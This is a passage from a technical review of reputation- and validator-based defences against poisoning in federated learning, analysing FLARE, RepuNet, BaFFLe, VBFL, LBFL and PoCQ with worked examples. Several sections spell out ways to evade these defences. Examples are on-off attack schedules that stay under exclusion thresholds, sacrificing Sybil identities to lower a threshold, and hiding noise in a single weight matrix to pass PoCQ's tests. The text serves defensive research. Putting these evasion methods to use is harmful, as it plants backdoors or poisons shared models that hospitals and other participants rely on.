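$$b = \frac{a}{a+r+2}, \qquad d = \frac{r}{a+r+2}, \qquad u = \frac{2}{a+r+2}.$$

The score is $b + cu$, where the base rate $c$ is the score the aggregator gives a participant with no history. With $c = 0.5$, this equals the Beta score.

| Accepted | Rejected | Score | Uncertainty |
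|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 75 | 25 | 0.75 | 0.02 |

If old results keep their full weight, a worker with 1,000 accepted updates would need 1,000 rejections for its reputation to fall back to 0.5. Designers can give old results less weight by multiplying the counts of accepted and rejected updates by, say, 0.9 before adding each new result. The total then never exceeds ten, so the uncertainty never falls below 0.17. OpenSkill ratings, which Gauntlet uses, also record uncertainty.

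### From a score to influence

The mildest use of a score is as a weight in the average. If worker $i$ has reputation $R_i$ and $n_i$ examples, the combined update is

$$\Delta = \frac{\sum_i R_i\, n_i\, \Delta_i}{\sum_i R_i\, n_i}.$$

With three workers of equal size and reputations of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, the third has 10% of the weight instead of 33%. It can offset this by sending an update 3.3 times as long, so the aggregator also has to limit the length of updates.

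The aggregator can instead select workers with high scores more often. This reduces a suspicious worker's influence, but gives an honest worker with a low score fewer chances to raise it.

Exclusion is the strictest option. If the aggregator stops evaluating an excluded worker, the worker's score can't recover, so one bad stretch leads to a permanent ban. PoCQ uses suspensions. Some systems use reputation to weight validators' votes as well as workers' updates.

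### On-off attacks

A worker can alternate between honest and malicious rounds to keep its reputation high enough. Suppose it attacks every fourth round under the moving average above, and the check catches it each time. Its score soon settles into a cycle:

$$0.58 \to 0.42 \to 0.48 \to 0.53 \to 0.58 .$$

The attacker's reputation stays far above 0.1, so the aggregator never excludes the attacker. It can even attack every third round without being excluded, since its reputation then cycles between about 0.40 and 0.26. If a newcomer behaves honestly in its first round and then attacks every second round, its reputation falls below 0.1 after the seventh attack.

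The ten-round window has an equivalent loophole. A worker can attack in three of every ten rounds forever, even three in a row, as long as it repeats the same pattern. The worker that attacks every fourth round also passes, because no ten consecutive rounds contain more than three of its attacks.

The loophole matters because checks miss some attacks. If the check caught every attack, the aggregator would drop every poisoned update and the attacker would do no harm. Over 1,000 rounds, an attacker that attacks every fourth round makes 250 attempts. If the check misses 10% of them, 25 poisoned updates get into the model, and a model replacement attack needs only one to succeed.

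Lewis, Varadharajan and Noman (2023), in *Attacks against Federated Learning Defense Systems and their Mitigation*, studied two attacks of this type. The worker alternates honest training with label flipping in one and with free-riding in the other. Both attacks evaded some well-known defences that scale each worker's update according to how anomalous its behaviour is. Lewis (2025), summarising his doctoral thesis, specifies that the on-off attack targets the versions of these defences that carry information from one round to the next.

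FoolsGold can illustrate why memory may help the attacker. Suppose two Sybils train honestly for three rounds and then both send the same malicious update. Assume that all updates have length 1, and that the two honest directions and the malicious one are at right angles to one another. In the attack round the Sybils' updates have a cosine similarity of 1. But FoolsGold compares sums over all rounds, and the similarity of the sums is

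$$\frac{(3h_1 + m)\cdot(3h_2 + m)}{\lVert 3h_1 + m\rVert\,\lVert 3h_2 + m\rVert} = \frac{1}{10},$$

where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the honest updates and $m$ is the malicious one. In the earlier FoolsGold example, two honest workers had the same similarity and kept their full weight. History helped in the test by Fung and colleagues because their Sybils attacked in every round.

### Good-mouthing and bad-mouthing without votes

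*Bad-mouthing* usually means giving an honest participant a false bad rating, and *good-mouthing* means giving an accomplice a false good one. Lewis and colleagues propose attacks that need no ratings. They say attackers can change how the defence judges a target by submitting copies of the target's updates, or negated copies.

Suppose a defence raises a worker's reputation when its update has a high cosine similarity with the plain average. There are ten workers. The target sends (0, 1), six others send (1, 0), and the last three are attackers:

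| Updates from the three attackers | Target's similarity with the average |
|---|---|
| (1, 0), like the majority | 0.11 |
| (0, 1), copies of the target's | 0.55 |
| (0, −1), negated copies | −0.32 |

The target behaves the same way in all three cases. Against FoolsGold, copying would have the opposite effect, because the target would look like a Sybil and lose its weight. An attacker therefore has to know which type of defence it faces. It also has to know the target's update, which is easy if the target is an accomplice and harder if a commit-and-reveal scheme hides every update until all have been submitted.

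Lewis and colleagues propose a new training algorithm, Viceroy, which they claim mitigates all of these attacks. They also give a proof that it converges and tolerates adversaries. The same team designed the attacks and the defence, so independent tests with an attacker who adapts to Viceroy would be more convincing.

### FLARE

Younesi, Kiss and colleagues (2025), in *FLARE*, combine three kinds of evidence in one reputation. A central aggregator keeps the scores, and every worker starts at 0.5. In each round:

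1. The aggregator calculates a *consistency score*, a moving average of the cosine similarity between the worker's update and its own past updates. The previous score counts for 0.7 and the new similarity for 0.3.
2. It calculates an *anomaly score* from the distance $d$ between the update and the average of all updates, measured in standard deviations. The score is 1 up to a distance of 2.5 and $e^{-0.5(d-2.5)}$ beyond that.
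3. It calculates a *temporal score* from how often the worker takes part and how much its response time varies.
4. It combines the three scores into $R$. A score gets more weight if it separates trusted from suspicious workers well, and the weights also depend on the stage of training and on recent attacks.
5. It sets a threshold of 0.5, raised by up to 0.4 as the model converges and lowered by half the share of suspicious workers.
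6. It excludes workers below half the threshold for that round. It shortens any update longer than the median and averages the rest, weighted by reputation and number of examples.
7. It adds 0.05 to the reputation of workers who stayed in and subtracts 0.15 from the others.

A worker that attacks every fourth round keeps its score under this rule, as it does with the moving average. Younesi and colleagues argue that the last step stops workers from gaming the system by alternating, because an attack lowers the score more than an honest round raises it. But three honest rounds raise the score by exactly as much as one attack lowers it.

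FLARE may not treat a single attack as suspicious. If a worker with consistency and temporal scores of 0.9 suddenly reverses its update, giving a cosine similarity of −0.9, its consistency score becomes 0.7 × 0.9 − 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.36. Even if its anomaly score is zero, the three scores average 0.42. With the threshold at 0.5, FLARE excludes only updates that score below 0.25, so it includes the reversed update at a reduced weight and then adds 0.05 to the worker's reputation.

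An attacker could also exploit the adjustable threshold by sacrificing a few identities to make the others harder to exclude. If three of ten selected workers send obviously bad updates, the threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.35 and the limit for exclusion from 0.25 to 0.175.

Some details of the published method are also unclear. The distance in step 2 adds up squared deviations over all parameters, so a typical honest worker training the digit model, which has 431,000 parameters, would have a distance of around 650. A limit of 2.5 makes sense only if the code rescales the distance. As printed, the algorithm also recalculates $R$ the next time the worker takes part, which would overwrite the adjustment from step 7.

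Younesi and colleagues tested FLARE with 100 workers, ten per round, on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographed house numbers). The table gives accuracy in per cent on non-IID data, with an alpha of 0.3 and 20% of workers malicious. The on-off attacker was honest 70% of the time. Statistical mimicry, an attack the researchers designed, mixes an honest update with an imitation of the honest average and adds a small push, always in the same direction.

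| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | 91.7 | 87.5 | 83.7 |
| Random noise | 90.6 | 88.6 | 86.3 |
| On-off | 92.5 | 87.0 | 83.7 |
| Statistical mimicry | 82.6 | 71.5 | 51.1 |
| LIE | 86.3 | 29.3 | 22.6 |

FLARE did well against on-off attackers. However, an attacker who is malicious 30% of the time is just over the limit of one round in four, so it loses reputation on average if FLARE detects every attack. Removing the penalties for bad rounds lowered accuracy under this attack by 7.8 points on MNIST, 6.8 on CIFAR-10 and 4.6 on SVHN. Replacing the gradual weights with a simple accept-or-reject decision lowered accuracy by 8.6 to 11.9 points, so gradual weighting seems to matter more than the penalties.

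LIE largely defeated FLARE on the two harder datasets, where random guessing among ten classes would give about 10% accuracy. Mimicry is hard to defend against for a similar reason, and its constant push may even improve the attacker's consistency score.

For IID data, Younesi and colleagues report only runs without an attacker. In those runs, FLARE reached the target accuracy in about 58 rounds on MNIST, 70 on CIFAR-10 and 77 on SVHN, faster than the seven methods they compared it with. On non-IID data without an attacker, FLARE had the highest accuracy, or tied for it, at every level of skew.

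They give no rate of false exclusions. They present a table of F1 scores as a measure of detection (F1 combines precision with the share of attackers caught). But these scores probably measure how well the model classifies images, because the table includes a score of 0.958 for MNIST with no attack, when there are no attackers to detect, and its scores for LIE equal the accuracies above.

### RepuNet

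Without a central server, each worker has to judge its neighbours itself. Marroqui Penalva, Martínez Beltrán and colleagues (2025), in *RepuNet*, base this judgement on four measurements between 0 and 1:

- how similar the neighbour's model is to the worker's own
- whether the neighbour changed an unusual share of its parameters
- whether its model arrived late
- whether it sent too many messages

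RepuNet gives the most weight to the measurements that have moved furthest from their past average. The effect is visible in the figures Marroqui Penalva and colleagues publish for one malicious neighbour, which began to attack in round 7:

| Measurement | Round 6 | Weight | Round 8 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Parameters changed | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
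| Arrival time | 0.93 | 0.28 | 0.94 | 0.10 |
| Messages | 0.88 | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.08 |

The weighted score falls from 0.85 to 0.43. With the weights from round 6, the score in round 8 would have been 0.64, because the neighbour still sent its models on time and sent few messages. RepuNet typically rejects models from neighbours that score below 0.6, so it would reject this neighbour's model with the new weights but not with the old ones.

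The worker then combines the new score with the neighbour's past reputation, and optionally with other workers' opinions:

$$\tilde{R} = \eta R + (1-\eta)\,\text{mean(opinions received)}.$$

If the result is below the threshold, the worker leaves that neighbour's model out of its average for the round. Otherwise it weights the model by reputation. It keeps scoring excluded neighbours, so they can recover.

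Using other workers' opinions allows bad-mouthing in its usual sense. Suppose a worker gives an honest neighbour 0.8 and sets $\eta$ to 0.5. Two other workers also report 0.8, but three report 0. The mean opinion is 0.32 and the final reputation is 0.56, so the worker rejects the neighbour's model. Marroqui Penalva and colleagues argue that the opinions are trustworthy because only workers with an active reputation module can send them, but a malicious worker could run the module and alter its output.

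RepuNet's tests used 10 to 25 workers and only non-IID data. The table below gives the trained model's F1 scores for classification, with 30% of workers malicious unless marked otherwise.

| Test | Without RepuNet | With RepuNet |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, alpha 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| Digits, alpha 0.5, 60% malicious | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| Digits, alpha 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| CIFAR-10, alpha 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
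| CIFAR-10, alpha 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Digits, attack every second round | 0.683 | 0.680 |
| Digits, attack every third round | 0.683 | 0.688 |

The comparison favours RepuNet because it uses scores from round 8 with the defence and from round 11 without it. In most tests the attack began in round 7, so the undefended model had been attacked for more rounds. The abstract also reports F1 scores above 95% for digits, but none in the table exceeds 69%.

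RepuNet made almost no difference against intermittent poisoning, but this does not prove that it failed, because the attack had little effect even on the undefended model. The tests with delayed models and floods of messages are more informative. In those tests, intermittent attackers regained some reputation between attacks, and Marroqui Penalva and colleagues suggest penalties that count past attacks for longer.

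They do not report a rate of false exclusions either. In four flooding tests that began in round 1, honest workers' reputations averaged at least 0.90 and attackers' averaged at most 0.39. Even with an average that high, one or two honest workers could have fallen below the threshold.

### Sharing assessments through a ledger

In FLARE only the aggregator has the scores, and in RepuNet a worker sends its opinions only to its neighbours. A ledger can make such scores and opinions available to everyone. Marroqui Penalva and colleagues describe a 2019 system by Kang and colleagues that stores contributions on a blockchain and calculates reputation from direct and indirect feedback.

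Subjective logic lets an aggregator use another party's assessment without fully trusting it. Suppose aggregator A has accepted all 40 updates from a worker, which gives a belief of 0.95 and a score of 0.98. Aggregator B has no history with the worker and trusts A's assessments at 0.5, so it halves A's belief to 0.48 and treats the other 0.52 as uncertainty. With a base rate of 0.5, the worker's score at B is 0.74, compared with 0.5 for a worker with no record at all.

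A ledger also preserves the history when a server shuts down. But it cannot verify that an assessment was honest, so a shared record can spread a false accusation further than RepuNet's messages would. Marroqui Penalva and colleagues avoid a blockchain because it requires extra computation and communication.

### New identities and the treatment of newcomers

A worker with a bad reputation can leave and register again. Newcomers start at 0.5 under the moving average above, so any worker with a lower score gains by re-registering. The worker that attacks every fourth round could reset its score from 0.42 to 0.5 after each attack.

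An attacker who can easily create new identities also doesn't need to build up a reputation before attacking. A newcomer that attacks immediately gets three attempts before it is excluded. If the check misses 10% of attacks, the chance that at least one of the three gets through is 1 − 0.9³ = 27%, so the attacker needs about four identities for each success.

Neither system above solves this problem. Younesi and colleagues assume that workers cannot forge identities, and Marroqui Penalva and colleagues place Sybil attacks outside their scope. RepuNet gives newcomers a default score of 0.6, which equals the usual threshold. Marroqui Penalva and colleagues mention an earlier system, based on Beta reputation, that requires workers to exceed an initial reputation threshold before they may take part.

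One remedy is to start newcomers at zero and evaluate their updates without adding them to the model. Under the moving average, a newcomer would need seven accepted updates in a row to reach 0.5. An attacker would have to train for seven rounds with each new identity, but so would honest newcomers, and the model wouldn't benefit from their data in the meantime. In a phone service where the aggregator picks each worker only a few times, most workers would never reach 0.5.

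A probation period also doesn't show what a worker will do afterwards. Al Mallah and colleagues describe a *pretence attack*, in which workers behave honestly for a fixed number of rounds and then attack.

### Honest workers who lose reputation every round

Scoring over many rounds corrects random mistakes but makes systematic ones worse. If a check rejects the cancer hospital's update in every round, its reputation falls below 0.1 after three rounds, just as a persistent attacker's would. After 30 rejections its Beta score is 0.03, with an uncertainty of only 0.06. The uncertainty depends on how many updates the aggregator has judged, so it stays low even if every judgement was wrong for the same reason.

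FLARE penalizes such a worker less because two of its three scores do not compare the worker with others. Suppose the ten hospitals repeat their original updates, with nine sending (+0.4, −0.4) and the cancer hospital sending (−0.4, +0.4). The cancer hospital is three standard deviations from the average on both biases, which gives it a distance of 4.2 and an anomaly score of 0.42. If it always takes part on time and its updates keep the same direction, its other two scores approach 1. If the three scores are weighted equally, its reputation is 0.81, and the aggregator keeps its update.

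But a malicious hospital can get the same reputation. If a hospital whose data is 90% tuberculosis cases swaps the two labels, it also sends (−0.4, +0.4). FLARE then gives the poisoned update the same weight, because a hospital that swaps them in every round is consistent with its past updates.

RepuNet sets the weights by comparing a neighbour's measurements with that neighbour's own history, so a model that is always different doesn't attract extra weight for being different. However, if none of the measurements has changed, RepuNet chooses the weights at random. An honest neighbour with a similarity of 0.3 and perfect scores on everything else then scores below 0.6 whenever the random weight for similarity exceeds 0.57, so it may lose its place in a round by chance.

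Slow connections can cause similar problems. FLARE lowers the reputation of workers with irregular response times, and RepuNet penalises late models. These penalties can help counter deliberate delays, but they also disadvantage a hospital with an unreliable network, even if its data is good.

### Long and short memory

A longer memory does not by itself stop on-off attacks. The moving average is $R \leftarrow \lambda R + (1-\lambda)s$, where a larger $\lambda$ means a longer memory. If the check rejects a share $q$ of the worker's updates, the score averages $1 - 2q$ in the long run, whatever $\lambda$ is. A worker that attacks every fourth round therefore averages 0.5, and a threshold of 0.1 will not exclude it.

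A longer memory does allow a stricter threshold. An honest worker whose updates fail 10% of the time averages 0.8, so a threshold of 0.6 would separate it from the attacker. With a short memory, chance alone would often push the honest worker below 0.6:

| $\lambda$ | Rounds until a result loses half its weight | Standard deviation of the honest worker's score | Straight rejections that take a score of 1 below 0.6 |
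|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3 | 0.20 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 0.14 | 3 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 0.04 | 23 |

With $\lambda = 0.99$, the honest worker's reputation is almost five standard deviations above the threshold, so random rejections will hardly ever exclude the worker. But a trusted worker that turns malicious can now attack 23 times in a row before exclusion. If it attacks every fourth round instead, it lasts for 39 attacks, until round 156. A long memory also slows an honest worker's recovery after a software fault or a change in its data.

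An aggregator can keep a short-term and a long-term score for each worker and exclude the worker if either falls too low. The short-term score, with $\lambda = 0.9$ and a threshold of 0.1, stops a continuous attack after at most six rejections. The long-term score, with $\lambda = 0.99$ and a threshold of 0.6, eventually removes anyone who attacks every fifth round or more often, but a worker who attacks every sixth round is never removed. The long-term score cannot apply to newcomers immediately, because a worker starting at 0.5 needs 23 accepted updates in a row to reach 0.6. An attacker who keeps registering new identities therefore faces only the short-term score.

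## Validators voting on updates

FLTrust needs a server that has its own clean data. A network without a server can instead let validators vote on updates based on their own data. If most validators are honest and have suitable data, they outvote the ones who lie or make mistakes.

Validators can vote on each update separately or on the model that combines them all. Voting on each update identifies which worker to exclude and preserves the other workers' contributions, but the validators have to see the individual updates. Voting on the combined model is compatible with secure aggregation, because the validators see only the model that everyone receives. However, a rejection discards the whole round, including the honest updates, and doesn't show who was responsible.

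### Voting on the combined model

Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2020), in *BaFFLe*, use votes on the combined model to detect backdoors. A server still runs the training. In each round it sends the new model and the last 21 accepted models to ten randomly chosen validators. Each validator then does the following:

1. For every class, it measures how often each model misses examples of that class and how often it wrongly assigns other examples to it. With ten classes, this gives 20 error rates per model.
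2. It calculates how much these rates changed from each model to the next.
3. It compares the latest set of changes with the earlier ones, using a standard measure of how far a point lies from its neighbours. If the latest changes stand out more than those of recently accepted models, it votes to reject.

If at least $q$ validators vote to reject, the server discards the new model and continues from the previous one.

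In the test on CIFAR-10, the attacker wanted the model to label cars in front of a striped background as birds. None of the validators had such pictures, but they could still notice the attack because planting the backdoor also changed the model's errors on ordinary images.

Andreina and colleagues tested only non-IID data, with an alpha of 0.9, and tried quorums from 3 to 9. With the default quorum of 5, the validators detected every model replacement attack on CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST. They wrongly rejected 2% to 3% of honest rounds on CIFAR-10 and none on FEMNIST. When the server judged the CIFAR-10 models without validators, using its own small dataset, it wrongly rejected 11% to 19% of honest rounds. When validators compared changes over roughly ten past models instead of twenty, they missed every attack on FEMNIST.

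An attacker who knows the method can train the backdoor so that error rates on the attacker's own data barely change. This worked poorly because the attacker can't see the validators' data. The validators missed 11% of these attacks under one of the three ways of dividing the data and none under the other two.

The quorum has to be high enough that malicious validators can't reject a good model by themselves, and low enough that honest validators can reject a bad one. Suppose $m$ of $n$ validators are malicious and a share $\rho$ of the honest ones fail to notice a backdoor. If honest validators never reject a clean model, the quorum must satisfy

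$$m < q \le (1-\rho)(n-m).$$

In the worst case that Andreina and colleagues observed, half of the validators missed an attack. They conclude that ten validators can include up to 3.33 malicious ones. Because votes are whole numbers, even three is too many. The quorum would have to be at least 4, but on average only 3.5 of the seven honest validators would vote to reject. A quorum of 3 or 4 can tolerate two malicious validators. A quorum of 5, the default in the tests, cannot tolerate even one when half of the honest validators miss the attack.

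*A Triad of Defenses to Mitigate Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Mazetto and Zarpelão, 2026) notes that BaFFLe relies on honest validators with representative data. Suppose a backdoor affects only one rare class, and 30% of participants have examples of it. The chance that at least five of ten validators have any is 15%, so in most rounds the validators who could notice the damage would be too few to reject the model.

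Discarding whole rounds also lets attackers stop training easily. If 20% of participants are malicious and ten workers contribute per round, 89% of rounds include at least one malicious worker. Even perfect detection would leave only about one usable round in nine. If only 1% are malicious, they could still spoil about 10% of rounds. A vote on the combined model therefore suits a large service with few attackers much better than an open network.

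Mazetto and Zarpelão propose limiting the damage from poisoned updates by dividing the workers into random groups, each with its own model. Every worker receives all the models and continues with the one that performs best on its own data. After training, the models vote on each prediction. A poisoned update affects only the groups its sender belongs to, but the groups have to be small because larger ones are more likely to include an attacker. With 20% of workers malicious, a group of three has a 51% chance of containing no attacker, while a group of five has only a 33% chance. Choosing models by performance also does little against a backdoor.

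### The chance of a colluding majority

When validators vote on single updates, a small committee usually judges each one to save time. If the committee is random, luck can give colluders a majority. Suppose 20 of 50 participants collude and a committee has five members. The probability that at least three of them are colluders is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \frac{\binom{20}{k}\binom{30}{5-k}}{\binom{50}{5}} = \frac{495{,}900 + 145{,}350 + 15{,}504}{2{,}118{,}760} \approx 0.31 .$$

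The colluders would therefore control about 31 of 100 committees, although they are a minority of the participants. A larger committee reduces the risk if most participants are honest and increases it if most are not:

| Colluders among 50 participants | Majority on a committee of 5 | Majority on a committee of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.8% | 0.04% |
| 20 | 31% | 17% |
| 30 | 69% | 83% |

Even a 4.8% risk is serious when a single poisoned update can plant a backdoor. If each round uses a new committee, ten colluders have about an even chance of controlling at least one committee within 14 rounds.

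Colluders can also get a poisoned update approved without a committee majority if honest validators make mistakes. If each honest validator approves a poisoned update 10% of the time, a committee with two colluders and three honest validators approves it whenever at least one of the three is wrong, which happens 27% of the time. Over all possible committees of five, these mistakes raise the chance that 20 colluders get a poisoned update approved from 31% to 42%.

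Li, Chen and colleagues (2021) proposed an early design of this kind in *A Blockchain-Based Decentralized Federated Learning Framework with Committee Consensus*. They acknowledge that honest communities would struggle to detect a community that is malicious as a whole, and suggest that the network might then need a trusted global check.

### Weighting votes by past quality

With equal votes, a newcomer has as much influence as a participant with a long record of good work. *Quality-weighted voting* uses reputation instead. If $z_j$ is 1 when validator $j$ approves an update and 0 when it rejects it, and $R_j$ is the validator's reputation, the committee accepts the update when

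$$\frac{\sum_j R_j z_j}{\sum_j R_j} > 0.5 .$$

Weighting votes by reputation helps if the colluders already have bad records. Three colluders with a reputation of 0.2 each have a combined weight of 0.6 and lose to two honest validators with 0.5 each, who have 1.0. But two colluders with a reputation of 0.9 each have a combined weight of 1.8 and outvote three honest validators with 0.5 each, who have 1.5. These two colluders hold 55% of the weight with 40% of the votes.

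Such a difference in reputation can easily arise. Under the moving average from the previous section, a newcomer reaches 0.9 after 16 accepted updates in a row. An honest participant with unusual data, whose updates fail a quarter of the time, stays around 0.5. The colluders only have to train properly for a while, which takes computation but doesn't reduce their influence.

A good record as a worker is weak evidence of honesty as a validator. A participant can send excellent updates in every round and still vote to accept an accomplice's poisoned update. If reputation depends only on a participant's own updates, false votes never lower it.

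### VBFL and LBFL

*Robust Blockchained Federated Learning with Model Validation and Proof-of-Stake Inspired Consensus* (Chen, Asif and colleagues, 2021) describes VBFL, a system that gives every participant a new role in each round. Workers train, validators vote on each update, and miners collect the votes into a block for the ledger. All votes count equally, and a tie counts as acceptance. With four validators, two colluders are therefore enough to get an accomplice's update accepted, but they need a third vote to get an honest update rejected.

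Their first idea was to reject an update if it made the previous shared model much less accurate on the validator's test data. This failed because honest training also caused a sharp drop. A shared model averages the work of many workers, and a few passes over one worker's data pull it towards that data. VBFL therefore has the validator train a model of its own for one pass, so that both models have gone through the same drop. The validator votes to reject if

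$$A(\text{validator's model}) - A(\text{worker's model}) > 0.08,$$

where $A$ is accuracy on the validator's test data. If the validator's model reaches 90%, it accepts a worker's model at 85% and rejects one at 80%.

Chen and colleagues tested VBFL on handwritten digits with 20 devices, of which 12 were workers, five validators and three miners in each round. Three of the devices were malicious and added strong noise to their updates whenever they were workers. VBFL reached 87% accuracy, 7.4 times the accuracy of plain averaging, which did hardly better than guessing. A run without attackers scored about ten percentage points higher than VBFL. Chen and colleagues attribute this gap to the loss of the malicious devices' training data, but that seems doubtful because the data was IID, so the other 17 devices still held about 85% of the examples of every digit.

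The test also gave validators two advantages that they would lack in practice. Every device used the full set of test digits, so all the validators had the same representative data. Chen and colleagues also chose the threshold of 0.08 from logs in which they knew which devices were malicious. They suggest that validators could learn a threshold from their own past training, but leave this for future work.

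In another run, malicious devices also reversed their votes whenever they became validators, which hardly changed the accuracy. However, this was a weak test of collusion. If roles are random, all three malicious devices are among the five validators in only 0.9% of rounds. In those rounds, no malicious workers are left for them to help, so they can only reject honest updates.

LBFL, a later system by Qiao and colleagues, also uses a committee whose members train for one pass and compare accuracy. According to Abed and colleagues, it scores a worker by combining this result with the number of examples and training passes the worker reports. Nobody can easily check either number, so a worker can raise its score by exaggerating them.

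A weakness of both VBFL and LBFL is that each validator tests updates on private data. Nobody else can check whether an update really failed the test, so a false vote looks the same on the ledger as an honest one.

### How PoCQ works

PoCQ tries to solve this problem by making validators publish the numbers behind each vote. Its tests compare updates with one another, so they need no test data and no extra training. Each round has five phases:

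1. **Commitment.** Each worker trains and publishes a hash of its update, together with the length of the change in each of the model's weight matrices. The model in the experiments has four such matrices, so each worker publishes four lengths. Once all the commitments are in, the worker sends the full update to its validators, who check that it matches the hash and the lengths.
2. **Assignment.** The hash of the previous block on the ledger determines which four to six validators judge each worker. Everyone can calculate the assignments.
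3. **Tests.** Each validator compares the update with its own and with the others it has received for judging. It tests length and direction separately, then publishes its vote with the results.
4. **Vote and penalties.** The network removes participants who provably broke the rules and discards their votes. The remaining votes count in proportion to reputation, and an update needs more than half of the weight. Reputations then rise or fall according to whether each participant's own update passed.
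5. **Combination.** A lottery chooses a leader, with better odds for participants with a high reputation. The accepted updates enter the model with weights proportional to reputation, and the leader adds the round's record to the ledger.

For the length test, the validator divides the length of each matrix in the worker's update by the median length for that matrix. It rejects the update if this ratio is above 2.5 or below 0.1 for at least two of the four matrices. For the direction test, it calculates the median of the other updates, parameter by parameter, and rejects the worker's update if its cosine similarity with this median is below −0.1.

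Suppose the median lengths are 2, 1, 4 and 0.5:

| Worker's lengths | Ratios | Flags | Length test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4, 3, 4.4, 0.6 | 1.2, 3.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 1 | Passed |
| 6, 3, 4.4, 0.6 | 3.0, 3.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 2 | Failed |
| 2, 1, 4, 500 | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1,000 | 1 | Passed |

Abed and colleagues allow one flag because unusual data often affects only one matrix of an honest update. But as the last row shows, the rule as described doesn't limit how much a single matrix can change, so an attacker could fill one with enormous random noise. The update would also pass the direction test, because random noise in thousands of parameters is almost at right angles to any given direction, which makes the cosine similarity close to zero. The experiments don't cover this case, because the Gaussian attack they tested added noise to every parameter.

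Penalties depend on the strength of the evidence. Permanent removal requires proof on the ledger, such as an update that does not match its hash, an exact copy of an earlier update, or a vote that contradicts the validator's own published results. A rejected update only lowers the worker's reputation, using the same moving average as before. If reputation falls below 0.1, the worker is suspended for five rounds and returns with a reputation of 0.5. Each further suspension lasts twice as long as the previous one.

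These temporary suspensions do little to help a worker whose data is always different. The cancer hospital's update has a cosine of −1 with the updates from the nine similar hospitals, so it fails the direction test every time. PoCQ suspends the hospital for five rounds after three counted rejections, for ten rounds after three more, and then for twenty. The hospital returns after each suspension, but none of its updates enters the model as long as the other hospitals disagree with it.

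### How well PoCQ detects poisoned updates

The table gives averages over the five attacks in the PathMNIST tests from the section on attacks. In those tests, 4 of 20 participants were malicious and the non-IID data had an alpha of 0.5. An update counts as rejected here if the validators voted it down or its sender was suspended.

| Data | Measure | PoCQ | VBFL | LBFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-IID | Precision | 0.581 | 0.391 | 0.181 |
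| Non-IID | True positive rate | 0.393 | 0.289 | 0.576 |
| Non-IID | False positive rate | 0.011 | 0.077 | 0.765 |
| IID | Precision | 0.878 | 0.171 | 0.287 |
| IID | True positive rate | 0.409 | 0.343 | 0.616 |
| IID | False positive rate | 0.002 | 0.357 | 0.456 |

Rejecting updates at random would give a precision of 0.20, because a fifth of the participants were malicious. LBFL on non-IID data and VBFL on IID data both had lower precision than that. LBFL caught the most malicious updates, but mainly because it rejected so many updates overall.

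PoCQ's averages combine very different results. On non-IID data, its precision was 0.99 against Gaussian noise and 1.00 against sign flipping, but 0.63 against Min-Max and 0.29 against the Fang attack. The Min-Max figure is based on only 16 rejected updates, 10 of them malicious. PoCQ rejected no LIE updates on non-IID data and only 2% of them on IID data.

Abed and colleagues also counted which participants each system had excluded at any point on non-IID data. Over the five attacks there were 20 malicious and 80 honest participants in total:

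| System | Malicious participants excluded | Honest participants excluded | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoCQ | 8 of 20 | 4 of 80 | 67% |
| VBFL | 12 of 20 | 25 of 80 | 32% |
| LBFL | 12 of 20 | 42 of 80 | 22% |

PoCQ excluded all four attackers in the Gaussian noise test but only four of the sixteen in the other tests. The total of 20 attackers implies that each attack was run only once, so chance may have affected some of these results.

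The differences in accuracy were much smaller. On non-IID data, average accuracy under attack was 76.8% for PoCQ, 76.1% for VBFL and 71.0% for LBFL, compared with 74.9% for plain averaging. On IID data, all four were between 77.4% and 78.2%. VBFL's false rejections therefore had little effect on its overall accuracy, although they might matter more to the excluded hospitals.

PoCQ's advantage over VBFL and LBFL may be smaller than these results suggest, because Abed and colleagues ran all the systems themselves, on a single dataset. On IID data they kept the published settings, but Chen and colleagues had chosen VBFL's threshold from logs of a different dataset and model. On non-IID data, VBFL and LBFL rejected almost every honest update at those settings, so Abed and colleagues gave each system the most permissive setting at which it could still train. They describe this as a concession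 to VBFL and LBFL. The permissive settings lower the two systems' false positive rates but can also make them miss more attacks.

Abed and colleagues may also not have tested VBFL as Chen and colleagues designed it. In the original, the validator trains its own model and measures the accuracy of the worker's model without retraining it. Abed and colleagues say that the validator retrains every update it receives. They use this to explain why VBFL caught none of the Gaussian noise on IID data, since the extra training repairs the damage before the validator measures it. The original procedure does not have this problem, and it needs only one training pass per validator, however many updates the validator judges.

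The difference also affects the comparison of running times. Validation took 125 milliseconds per validator per round for PoCQ, 253 for LBFL and 1,530 for VBFL. PoCQ's tests are certainly fast, and the whole protocol added only about 8% to the length of a round. But the gap between PoCQ and VBFL probably depends on how much retraining the tested version of VBFL did.

PoCQ fails against a coordinated majority. With ten sign-flipping attackers among 20 participants, accuracy fell to 13.2% with PoCQ, 18.6% with VBFL and 4.7% with LBFL. The size of PoCQ's comparison groups helps explain this. A validator judging five workers compares each worker's update with five others, which are the validator's own and those of the other four workers. When 4 of the 20 participants are malicious, an honest validator judging an honest worker has a 2% chance that at least three of those five updates are malicious.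 With ten attackers, the chance is 38%, even before PoCQ suspends any honest participants. Larger committees did not prevent the drop in accuracy, because the larger groups contained the same share of attackers.

### Validators who reject honest updates

Abed and colleagues tested PoCQ against bad-mouthing validators, who voted to reject every update they judged:

| Attackers among 20 participants | Bad-mouthing validators removed | Honest participants suspended | Accuracy |
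|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bad-mouthing | 3 | 0 | 76.65% |
| 6 bad-mouthing | 6 | 0 | 76.77% |
| 9 bad-mouthing | 9 | 0 | 75.80% |
| 6 bad-mouthing, 4 using the Fang attack | 6 | 4 | 67.72% |

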